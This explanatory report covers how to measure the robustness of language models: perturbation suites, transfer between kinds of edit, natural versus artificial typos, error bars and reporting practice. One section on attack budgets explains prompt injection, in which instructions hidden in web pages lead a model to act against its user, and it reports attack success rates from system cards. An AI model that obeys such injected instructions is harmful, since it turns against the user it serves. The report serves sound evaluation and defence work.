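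For the most dramatic robustness result in *aiXamine*, Deniz and colleagues report that one way of training a small model to imitate a larger one cut adversarial robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. But the tasks in AdvGLUE have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score between 33% and 50%. A score of 2.6 suggests that most responses contained no usable answer, which is a serious fault but different from being fooled by an attack.

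They also found that models stayed in the same broad tiers when different users gave the tests different weights, but that the order within a tier depended on the weights. A single overall ranking is therefore more reliable for separating strong models from weak ones than for choosing between two strong ones.

Nobody seems to have tested a large collection of language models with random edits, a fresh attack on each model and new texts from another population, all for the same task and with clean accuracy recorded. The number of models is no longer the main obstacle. If the true correlation in text were 0.24, as it is for image corruptions, it would take about 67 independent models to distinguish it from zero at the usual 95% level. Language models from the same family are far from independent, so the number needed in practice is higher, but more than 120 is a reasonable start.

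## Why is one perturbation score an incomplete measure of robustness?

A perturbation score measures how well a model performs on the edits in one test suite, and the same model can perform badly on other edits. There are still good reasons to hope that one score is enough.

### The case for a single score

Perturbation suites take little computing time. Romanou and colleagues tested the open-weight models in their study in runs of 5 to 15 minutes on one GPU, about 300 GPU-hours in all. The suites also need few new labels, because most edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Moradi and Samwald concluded that a program could apply most of their fourteen edits without human supervision.

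Each perturbed item is also compared with its own original, so a drop in score can't be due to harder questions or different labelling rules, as it can on a shifted dataset. Since only one thing has changed, the tester knows what caused the failure and may be able to fix it, for example by running a spelling checker on the input.

A single score would be enough if it ranked models in much the same order as the other tests, even without covering every possible change.

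A low score is informative on its own. If label-preserving edits lower a model's accuracy by more than chance would, the model has a weakness, even if it does well on another test. A high score shows only that the model handles the edits and severities tested, and even there a random sample can miss rare failures that an attack would find. The main objections to using a single score are therefore about how to interpret a high one.

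### Different edits favour different models

In Brittlebench's main results, a different model does best on each of the four groups of edits. The table gives the worst drop in each group, in percentage points.

| Group of edits | Smallest drop | Second smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to words | Claude Opus 4.5 (6.49) | Llama 3.1 70B (7.08) | Llama 3.1 8B (9.42) |
| Padding | GPT-5 (0.77) | Claude Opus 4.5 (1.87) | Llama 3.1 8B (21.61) |
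| Added context | Qwen3 4B (0.79) | Qwen3 32B (0.83) | Llama 3.1 8B (14.78) |
| Paraphrase | Llama 3.1 70B (−0.01) | Llama 3.1 8B (0.00) | GPT-5 (5.66) |

Most of these wins are too narrow to mean much. For padding, GPT-5's confidence interval runs from 0 to 10.9 points and contains Claude Opus 4.5's entire interval. For added context, Qwen3 4B ranks first, 0.04 points ahead of Qwen3 32B. Dividing each model's drop by its clean accuracy reverses their order, with Qwen3 4B losing 1.04% of its correct answers and Qwen3 32B losing 1.02%.

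Paraphrasing raised the average scores of both Llama 3.1 models, but the main table seems to record these gains as a drop of about zero, so the two models tie on this test.

Ranking the eight models separately on each of the four groups of edits gives six pairwise rank correlations, which range from −0.48 to 0.38 and average 0.02. With only eight models, however, a rank correlation must be above about 0.74 to be distinguishable from zero, so moderate agreement is still possible. No two models clearly change order between groups once the published confidence intervals are taken into account. Llama 3.1 8B comes last in three of the four groups, which hints at some general fragility, although unreadable answers may explain part of its losses.

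The differences are clearer within one model. Padding with quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, while newlines lowered it by 1.6 and spaces did not lower it. A tester who padded only with spaces would have concluded that the model was robust to padding.

In an older study, Moradi and Samwald found that the more robust of two models can change from one test to another, which Brittlebench did not find. They compared ELMo, which builds its representation of each word from the letters, with XLNet, which learned to predict words in many different orders. The table shows how many points each model lost.

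| Task | Inserted letter, ELMo | Inserted letter, XLNet | Changed word order, ELMo | Changed word order, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 4.4 | 13.9 | 21.9 | 8.9 |
| Sentiment | 7.9 | 14.8 | 21.7 | 9.3 |
| Question answering | 4.9 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 7.6 |

ELMo is more robust to inserted letters and XLNet to changed word order, as their designs would suggest. ELMo's lower accuracy on clean text can't fully explain its smaller drop from inserted letters, because on the first two tasks it also scores higher than XLNet on the edited text. This pattern is weaker in entity recognition, and the models are almost tied on sentence similarity. Some of the reordered texts no longer made sense, so the exact losses are uncertain. Even so, testing only letter edits would lead to a different choice of model than testing only word-order edits.

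A suite's results on one task may also not carry over to another. On multiple-choice questions, padding lowered the scores of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by similar amounts, at most 5.4 and 6.7 points respectively. On GSM8K mathematics problems, it lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 44.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5. Some of the larger drop may come from answers in the wrong format, but a tester who had seen only the multiple-choice results would not have expected such a large drop.

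Most suites apply one edit at a time, but real inputs can contain several. In a survey for *NLPerturbator* (2024), a study of requests to code-writing models, 45 of the 52 practitioners who gave valid responses thought that several kinds of error could occur in the same prompt. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than with single edits.

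A score at one severity of perturbation is also a poor guide to the score at another. In tests on two larger models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased and more sharply when there were many quotation marks, but it changed little or irregularly with extra spaces and newlines.

### Does training against one edit help with others?

If robustness were a single quality, making a model more robust to one kind of edit should also make it more robust to others. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) tested this with RoBERTa-large in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*. (This is a different team from the Gupta and colleagues of earlier sections.) The model read a table of facts and judged whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

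They edited the statements in five ways. Letter edits and paraphrases normally preserve the correct answer, but changes to negation, numbers or place names often reverse it, so these three are closer to what this report calls contrast sets than to invariance tests. They trained a separate copy of the model on 500 examples of each edit, and another copy on a mix with 500 examples of each. They then tested every copy on 1,000 new examples of each edit.

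| Extra training | Unedited (%) | Letters (%) | Negation (%) | Numbers (%) | Places (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Letters | 75.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Places | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
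| Paraphrase | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |
| All five | 72.6 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Training on numbers raised accuracy by 18.2 points on numbers and 12.8 points on places, but lowered it by 10 points on letter edits. Each score on edited text has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, but it could explain the 1.9-point gain on letter edits after training on letters.

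The model may have learned to answer "contradiction" too readily, because a changed number or place often makes a true statement false. This could account for the transfer between numbers and places without any improvement in reading, and it would explain why both kinds of training hurt accuracy on unedited statements. Comparing how often the model gave each answer before and after training would show whether this happened.

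Training on all five edits together avoided most of the damage, but it improved accuracy only on the three edits that can reverse the answer. Training on them one after another worked less well, because accuracy on the earlier edits fell as the model was trained on later ones. When training started with number edits and ended with letter edits, accuracy on number edits ended at 56.1%, 11 points lower than with no extra training.

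These results show that training can make a model better at handling one kind of edit and worse at handling another, but not how often the two abilities go together in models without that training. Better data could help a model handle both typos and paraphrases, even if training on typos does nothing for paraphrases.

Prompting appeared to transfer much more widely, but most of this transfer seems to come from having worked examples, whatever edits they contain. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a description of one kind of edit, with worked examples. Compared with a prompt with no examples, the prompt about letter edits raised accuracy on edited statements from 51% to 67.6% for letters and from 53% to 65.3% for negation. But a prompt with examples from the unedited data averaged 64.2% over the five kinds of edit, higher than four of the five specialised prompts and only 3 points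 below the one about letters.

### Edits that a model easily recognises

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, offer a reason why the same edit affects models differently. They propose that an edit does more harm to a model that can easily learn to recognise it. To measure how easily a model does so, they gave every training text a random label, 0 or 1, and applied the edit to a share p of the texts labelled 1. The edit was then the only useful clue to the label. After training, they tested the model on new texts labelled 1, with and without the edit:

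learnability at p = accuracy with the edit − accuracy without it

A model that has learned nothing gets about half of the labels right in both cases, so its learnability is near zero. A model that has fully learned to recognise the edit labels every edited text 1 and every unedited text 0, so its accuracies are 100% and 0% and its learnability is 1. Zhang, Pan and colleagues repeated this for values of p from 0.1% to 100% and averaged the results using a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to edits that a model learns from few examples.

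The study tested eight edits on four models and three datasets. In a separate experiment, the models were trained normally and then measured for how much accuracy they lost under each edit. The rank correlation between learnability (how easily a model could learn to recognise an edit) and the change in accuracy was between −0.64 and −0.82, so models tended to lose more accuracy on edits that were easier to recognise. On average, the most recognisable edit on film reviews was replacing letters with similar-looking digits ("qui3t" for "quiet"), and the least recognisable was adding or removing spaces.

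Which perturbation was easier to learn depended on the model. TextRNN, an older type of network, learned to recognise doubled punctuation much more easily than shuffled words (2.05 against 0.59 on the combined scale), while BERT learned shuffled words more easily (1.77 against 1.35). If learnability does predict harm, TextRNN would look more robust than BERT on a test of shuffled words and less robust on a test of doubled punctuation.

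Zhang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognising an edit causes the harm. The severity of the edit could explain much of the correlation, because an edit that changes most of the letters in a text is easier to notice and more likely to hide information. The experiments also covered only older models and tasks with two possible answers.

### A model can pass by ignoring its input

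A classifier that answers "positive" to every text passes every invariance test and has a brittleness score of zero. But it fails every contrast set that contains both positive and negative reviews, because it gets the negative ones wrong.

Low clean accuracy would reveal this classifier's flaw, so the argument is stronger for a model that ignores only part of its input. Suppose a classifier ignores the word "not" but otherwise classifies reviews correctly. If "not" decides the answer in 5% of reviews, its clean accuracy is 95%. It could pass every typo and spacing test, yet it would label "I would not recommend this film" positive. A contrast set that adds or removes "not" would reveal this flaw.

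Training a model to ignore differences in wording could in principle make it more likely to miss changes in meaning, such as negation. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues trained RoBERTa on paraphrases, its accuracy on changes to negation fell from 46.9% to 40.8%. Training on negation raised accuracy on negation to 71.9% but lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 67.1% to 62.4%. These results fit a trade-off, but they are weak evidence for one. Training on paraphrases didn't improve accuracy on paraphrases either, so the model may not have become less sensitive to wording.

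None of this excuses a model that fails an invariance test, which still reveals an error if the edit was label-preserving.

### Do artificial errors resemble human ones?

When people mistype, they tend to hit neighbouring keys or swap letters typed with different hands, and they tend to make more mistakes in longer words. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that imitates these patterns for the keyboards of twelve languages. Human judges then assessed whether the errors in a set of sentences looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences with keyboard-based errors, compared with 4.8 with errors that ignored the keyboard. The difference was smaller in most other languages, and in Arabic there was no significant difference.

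Zhao and colleagues also found that models handled the keyboard-based errors better, and suggest that the training data may have contained similar mistakes. If so, test suites with uniformly random typos exaggerate the harm typos do. However, the keyboard-based errors were also artificial, and errors that look natural to a judge may not occur in practice.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a more direct comparison in which people retyped questions from a question-answering dataset without being allowed to correct their mistakes. On average, artificial misspellings did slightly more harm than these real ones. The survey also notes that researchers disagree on what counts as a natural misspelling. Some include mistakes by people learning a language, and others include errors made by software that reads scanned pages.

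By contrast, Moradi and Samwald tested seven character-level edits and found that replacing words with misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones produced the lowest score for every model on every task. This edit lowered RoBERTa's score for classifying questions from 93.1 to 60.5, while none of the other character edits took it below 76. One possible reason is that commonly misspelled words tend to be long and important to the meaning, whereas a random edit may fall on a word that hardly matters. The harm would then depend on which words contain errors as well as on what the errors look like.

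Real changes to text also include much more than typos. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in Wikipedia-based question-answering datasets with versions from the articles' edit histories. They kept only questions whose answers still appeared in the new passage. On two versions of SQuAD, the overall scores of 16 fine-tuned models fell by at most 1.5%.

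The location of an edit seemed to matter more than its type. In a sample of questions that every model still answered correctly, the sentence with the answer was unchanged 71.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for questions that at least one model now got wrong. Some edits helped the models, including a few acts of vandalism. The small average drop in performance suggests that models cope well with ordinary revisions to an encyclopedia, but it gives little indication of how they handle hurried typing.

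Training on artificial errors can still make models more robust to natural ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports this result for human spelling errors taken from Wikipedia edits and corrected essays. Wu and colleagues also made their fine-tuned models more robust to real revisions by training them on artificial edits. This sometimes helped more than training on real edits, but the models still did worse on the revised passages than on the originals.

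Training on realistic errors can work better than training on random ones when the goal is to handle human mistakes. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) trained two versions of a spelling corrector. On typos from a company's search logs, the version trained on realistic errors scored 56.84, compared with 43.70 for the version trained on uniformly random errors. The realistic errors had an advantage because they copied patterns from the same logs. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that models could learn to handle several types of error, but that human errors had features that existing models could not easily capture.

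These studies show that artificial and human errors overlap but are not interchangeable. They provide less evidence on whether a typo suite can rank models correctly, because most of them compare average harm. A suite could exaggerate the damage from typos and still put the models in the right order. To check the order, researchers would need to test many models on both artificial errors and recorded human ones. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) bases its artificial errors on real ones, estimating how common each type is in collections of real mistakes and generating errors in the same proportions.

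### Training on the test's own edits

A developer can use a published suite's program to make unlimited training examples with the same edits. Even if the test questions stay secret, the model will have been trained on the kinds of change that the suite measures. Such training can change a score substantially, though the studies above don't show that any developer of a commercial model has done it. With only 500 examples, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues raised accuracy on changes to negation by 25 points, but accuracy fell by almost 6 points on unedited statements and by 4.5 on letter edits. The negation score alone would not have shown those losses.

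Models may learn to handle the most conspicuous edits most easily. Zhang, Pan and colleagues found that adding edited texts to the training data helped most with edits that models easily recognised (rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85), which were also the edits that did most harm before this training. On a test made up of conspicuous edits, one model could therefore score very badly and the next much better, even if subtler errors remained almost as harmful.

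In the HotFlip experiments, training on random character changes barely reduced the success rate of an attack that searches for damaging edits. A model could therefore do very well on a suite of random changes and remain almost as vulnerable to the attack.

A higher score after training on the suite's edits can still partly reflect a real gain in robustness. The translation and Wikipedia studies both found that training on artificial errors helped with real ones. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also tested their jointly trained model on about 100 statements with swapped words, an edit not used in its training, and found that more training on the other five edits helped. But the suite's score alone doesn't show how much of the gain is general and how much comes from practice on familiar edits. If only one of two models has trained on those edits, equal scores are no longer evidence that the two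 will handle other changes equally well.

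## Which tests does a given robustness claim need?

A developer who wants to know whether a model is robust first has to decide what it must withstand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, puts this decision before any choice of benchmark. Evaluators should write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, and should keep the test conditions as close to real use as is practical. Three common claims then lead to three different tests:

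| Claim | Test | What the tester must specify |
|---|---|---|
| "It tolerates users' typing errors" | Perturbation suite with errors at the rates seen in users' messages | Types and rates of error |
| "It withstands someone trying to fool it" | Attack that adapts to any defence | Allowed edits, number of attempts, what the attacker can see |
| "It will work for new users next year" | Texts from those users or the latest period, then monitoring after release | Who the users are, how often to check |

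### Typing errors at observed rates

A tester can find the right error rates by correcting a sample of users' messages by hand and counting the errors of each type. The rate matters because errors in at most 10% of words, as in the French study by Yu and colleagues, reduce accuracy far less than errors in half of them.

A suite that applies the average error rate to every message can still fail to test the model on the messages with the most errors. For example, users might misspell 4% of their words overall, but one message in 20 might have errors in a quarter of its words while the rest have errors in about 3%. The tester can avoid this problem by running the model on both the original messages in the corrected sample and their corrected copies. This measures the effect of real errors, but correcting enough messages to include the rare, badly typed ones takes a lot of work.

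### Attacks with a stated budget

Recent figures on prompt injection show why a claim about attacks needs to state how many attempts the attacker was allowed. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. This goal differs from making a classifier choose the wrong label, but the number of attempts matters in the same way.

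VentureBeat reported attack results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's document describing its tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The published attack success rate for the same model could therefore be 0% or 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts.

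A tester can't work out the attack success rate for many attempts from the rate for one. In a comparison of earlier system cards, VentureBeat reported that the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The real rate rises much more slowly, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and almost every attempt fails in others. Only a test with the full number of attempts can show how many scenarios are that hard to attack.

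By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting much lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Zero successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The reported figures all come from Anthropic's report on its own product, so independent replication would be stronger evidence.

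If a product includes a filter, the attack has to target the model and the filter together, because attacks that don't account for a defence tend to make it look stronger than it is. An Anthropic system card has a section on adaptive attackers that covers coding separately from other settings.

### New users and later dates

A tester can use past texts to estimate how much performance a model will lose over one year, for example by training it on texts up to the end of 2024 and testing it on texts from 2025. This estimate doesn't cover new groups of users, so testing for them requires a separate sample. In the LENS study, performance losses across user groups were very different from losses over time.

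The rehearsal also assumes that next year will change as much as last year did, so the developer has to keep checking after release. If staff label 200 randomly chosen messages a month and the model's accuracy is about 80%, each monthly figure has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a drop of less than about 5.5 points could easily be chance. Pooling a year's checks reduces the standard error to 0.8 points, but by then the model may have been making extra mistakes for months. A separate report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-4, covers the practices and challenges of monitoring after deployment.

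### An invented case

The following company, classifiers and scores are invented. An energy company wants a program to label complaints as urgent or routine. It has 1,000 past complaints that call-centre staff typed up with almost no errors. Classifiers A and B each label 80% of them correctly, and do equally well on urgent and routine ones. In future, customers will type their own complaints, so the company runs three more tests:

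- It adds typos to the 1,000 complaints at the rates found in its customers' emails.
- It attacks the routine complaints with up to 20 rewordings each. The attacker sees the label every time and stops when a complaint that is still routine comes back as urgent.
- It labels 500 complaints that customers in a new region typed themselves.

| Test | A (% correct) | B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original complaints | 80 | 80 |
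| Typos at observed rates | 78 | 74 |
| Attack, up to 20 rewordings | 31 | 55 |
| New region | 67 | 72 |

If customers in the home region never see the label, they can't search for wording that changes it, and A is the better choice. If the company chose by the average of the last three rows, it would wrongly pick B, which averages 67% to A's 59%.

If the website shows the label at once and lets people edit and resubmit, some will look for words that move them up the queue. Let s be the share of complaints that come from such people, and assume that the attack imitates them well:

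expected accuracy of A = 78(1 − s) + 31s

expected accuracy of B = 74(1 − s) + 55s

B is ahead when 24s > 4(1 − s), that is, when s is above 1/7, or about 14%. The company could also hide the label, which might be cheaper than changing classifiers.

B does better in the new region too. The company shouldn't subtract a further loss for typos there, because the 500 complaints already contain their writers' errors.

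### How large a difference has to be

A's loss of 2 points from typos could be partly chance. Suppose typos turn 6% of the 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. If a and b are the shares that turn wrong and right, and n is the number of items:

**standard error of the drop = √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]**

For classifier A, the standard error is √[(0.10 − 0.0004) / 1,000], or about 1.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to 4 points, so the drop is barely distinguishable from chance. If the company tested typos on a separate sample of 1,000 complaints, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), the 1.8 points given earlier for an unpaired test. It would need about 3,200 complaints in each sample to match the paired test's precision.

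The same method works for comparing two models. If only model A is right on 9% of the misspelled complaints and only model B is right on 5%, A's lead is 4 points with a standard error of 1.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free", because it only requires that both models answer the same questions, and recommends reporting the paired differences and their standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows why pairing matters on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. In an unpaired comparison, two models near 50% accuracy would have to differ by about 11 points to reach the usual threshold of significance.

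A classifier's results on two populations can't be paired item by item, because the complaints are different. B's drop from 80% to 72% in the new region has a standard error of about 2.4 points. When comparing B with A in that region, the results can be paired, because both classifiers label the same 500 complaints.

Edited copies of the same item are not independent of each other. If the company made five misspelled copies of each of 200 complaints, it would have 1,000 results but only 200 independent complaints. If the five copies always gave the same result, the true standard error would be more than twice that given by a formula that assumes 1,000 independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this underestimate by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors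 reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### What a report should contain

Readers will have different uses in mind, so a robustness report needs enough detail for each of them to find the relevant figure. It should give:

- Accuracy for each type of edit at each severity, with the number of items.
- The average over all edited copies, and the share of items that the model gets right in every copy. The number of copies belongs beside the second figure, which can only fall as the tester adds more. For an attack, the report should also state the allowed edits, the number of queries, what the attacker could see and whether the attack took account of the defences.
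- The share of edited items that kept their correct answer, according to human checkers. Attacks need this figure for their successes alone, since those are the most likely to be invalid.
- In-distribution accuracy beside shifted accuracy, with the source and dates of both datasets. In the invented case, A and B have the same in-distribution accuracy, so B's 5-point lead in the new region is also its lead in effective robustness.
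- Calibration on the edited and shifted items as well as the original ones. If the energy company sends complaints to a person whenever the classifier is unsure, it depends on the classifier being unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also recommends that reports include worst-case outcomes, variation between runs and sensitivity to perturbations. Its researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and ran each task five times. They found that wrong answer keys distort calibration more than accuracy. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the known errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. An edit that changes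 the correct answer creates the same kind of error, so the human check protects the calibration figures too.

### Tools that make results comparable

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a unified framework for robustness tests and built a toolkit for it, RobTest. It has eight kinds of edit, each with a tag for whether ordinary users, attackers or both would produce it:

| Kind of edit | Likely source |
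|---|---|
| Typos, look-alike characters, misspellings that sound right | Both |
| Synonyms, other words that fit the context, changed word endings, changed sentence structure | Users |
| Irrelevant text added at the end | Attackers |

For each kind, RobTest reports average and worst-case accuracy at several severities. It then combines the severities into one score. If θ₁ is the accuracy under the heaviest edits and θₙ the accuracy under the lightest, the calculation starts with V₁ = θ₁ and continues:

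Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

With β = 0.5, the lightest edits get half the weight in the final score and the next lightest get a quarter. RoBERTa-base averaged 90.1% under the lightest random typos and 54.4% under the heaviest, and its combined score was 82.7. Chen and colleagues chose this weighting because heavier edits are more often invalid. They recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasize heavily edited texts, but in their formula a smaller β gives those texts less weight.

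The weights also don't reflect how often users make errors. A company that knows its customers' error rate should use the accuracy at that rate instead of the combined score. The framework doesn't cover texts from new populations, and the demonstration included only two sizes of one model. The larger was more robust to all eight kinds of edit, so the experiment gives no example of a ranking that changes with the kind of edit.

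The *perturber* service that Tran released in 2026 addresses the narrower problem that research teams implement the same edit slightly differently, which keeps their scores from being comparable. A tester supplies a text, the name of an edit, its settings and a seed, and gets back the edited text. All 63 of the edits that don't rely on a language model gave identical output when Tran repeated them 20 times with each of five seeds. Its catalogue also marks which edits a real user could plausibly produce, so a tester can leave out hidden instructions and other edits that change the task.

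Scores from two studies are still comparable only if both use the same settings, so each study should publish its settings, seed and software version. Sixteen edits, including the paraphrases, use a language model and may produce different text each time, so the only safe course is to publish the edited texts. The service doesn't run the model under test, compute a score, search for harmful edits or supply texts from other populations.

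NVIDIA offers a tool for checking sensitivity to instructions, with 20 ready-made prompts for mathematics and 20 for multiple-choice questions. One of its measures is the share of answer pairs that agree. If three prompts produce the answers A, A and C, one of the three pairs agrees and the score is 33%. As with any invariance test, this score has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every prompt.

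### What official guidance covers

Official guidance is most developed for automated benchmarks, which include perturbation suites. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, in January 2026. The draft is mainly about capabilities, but according to the Princeton comment, it also notes that many of its practices apply to robustness, discusses prompt sensitivity and lists worst-case measurement as an emerging practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check that a test has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and to compare automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample.

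That guidance leaves out red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. Governments do run such tests, and a NIST presentation (2026) lists assessments of how well leading models withstand novel attacks. As for use in new settings, NIST's pilot evaluation report says that methods for measuring robustness across a wider range of contexts are still in development.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) comes closest to an official method for matching tests to claims. It sets out four stages for building a test plan around an organisation's objectives, rather than prescribing the same tests for everyone. Public comments closed on 6 October 2026, and the final version may differ.
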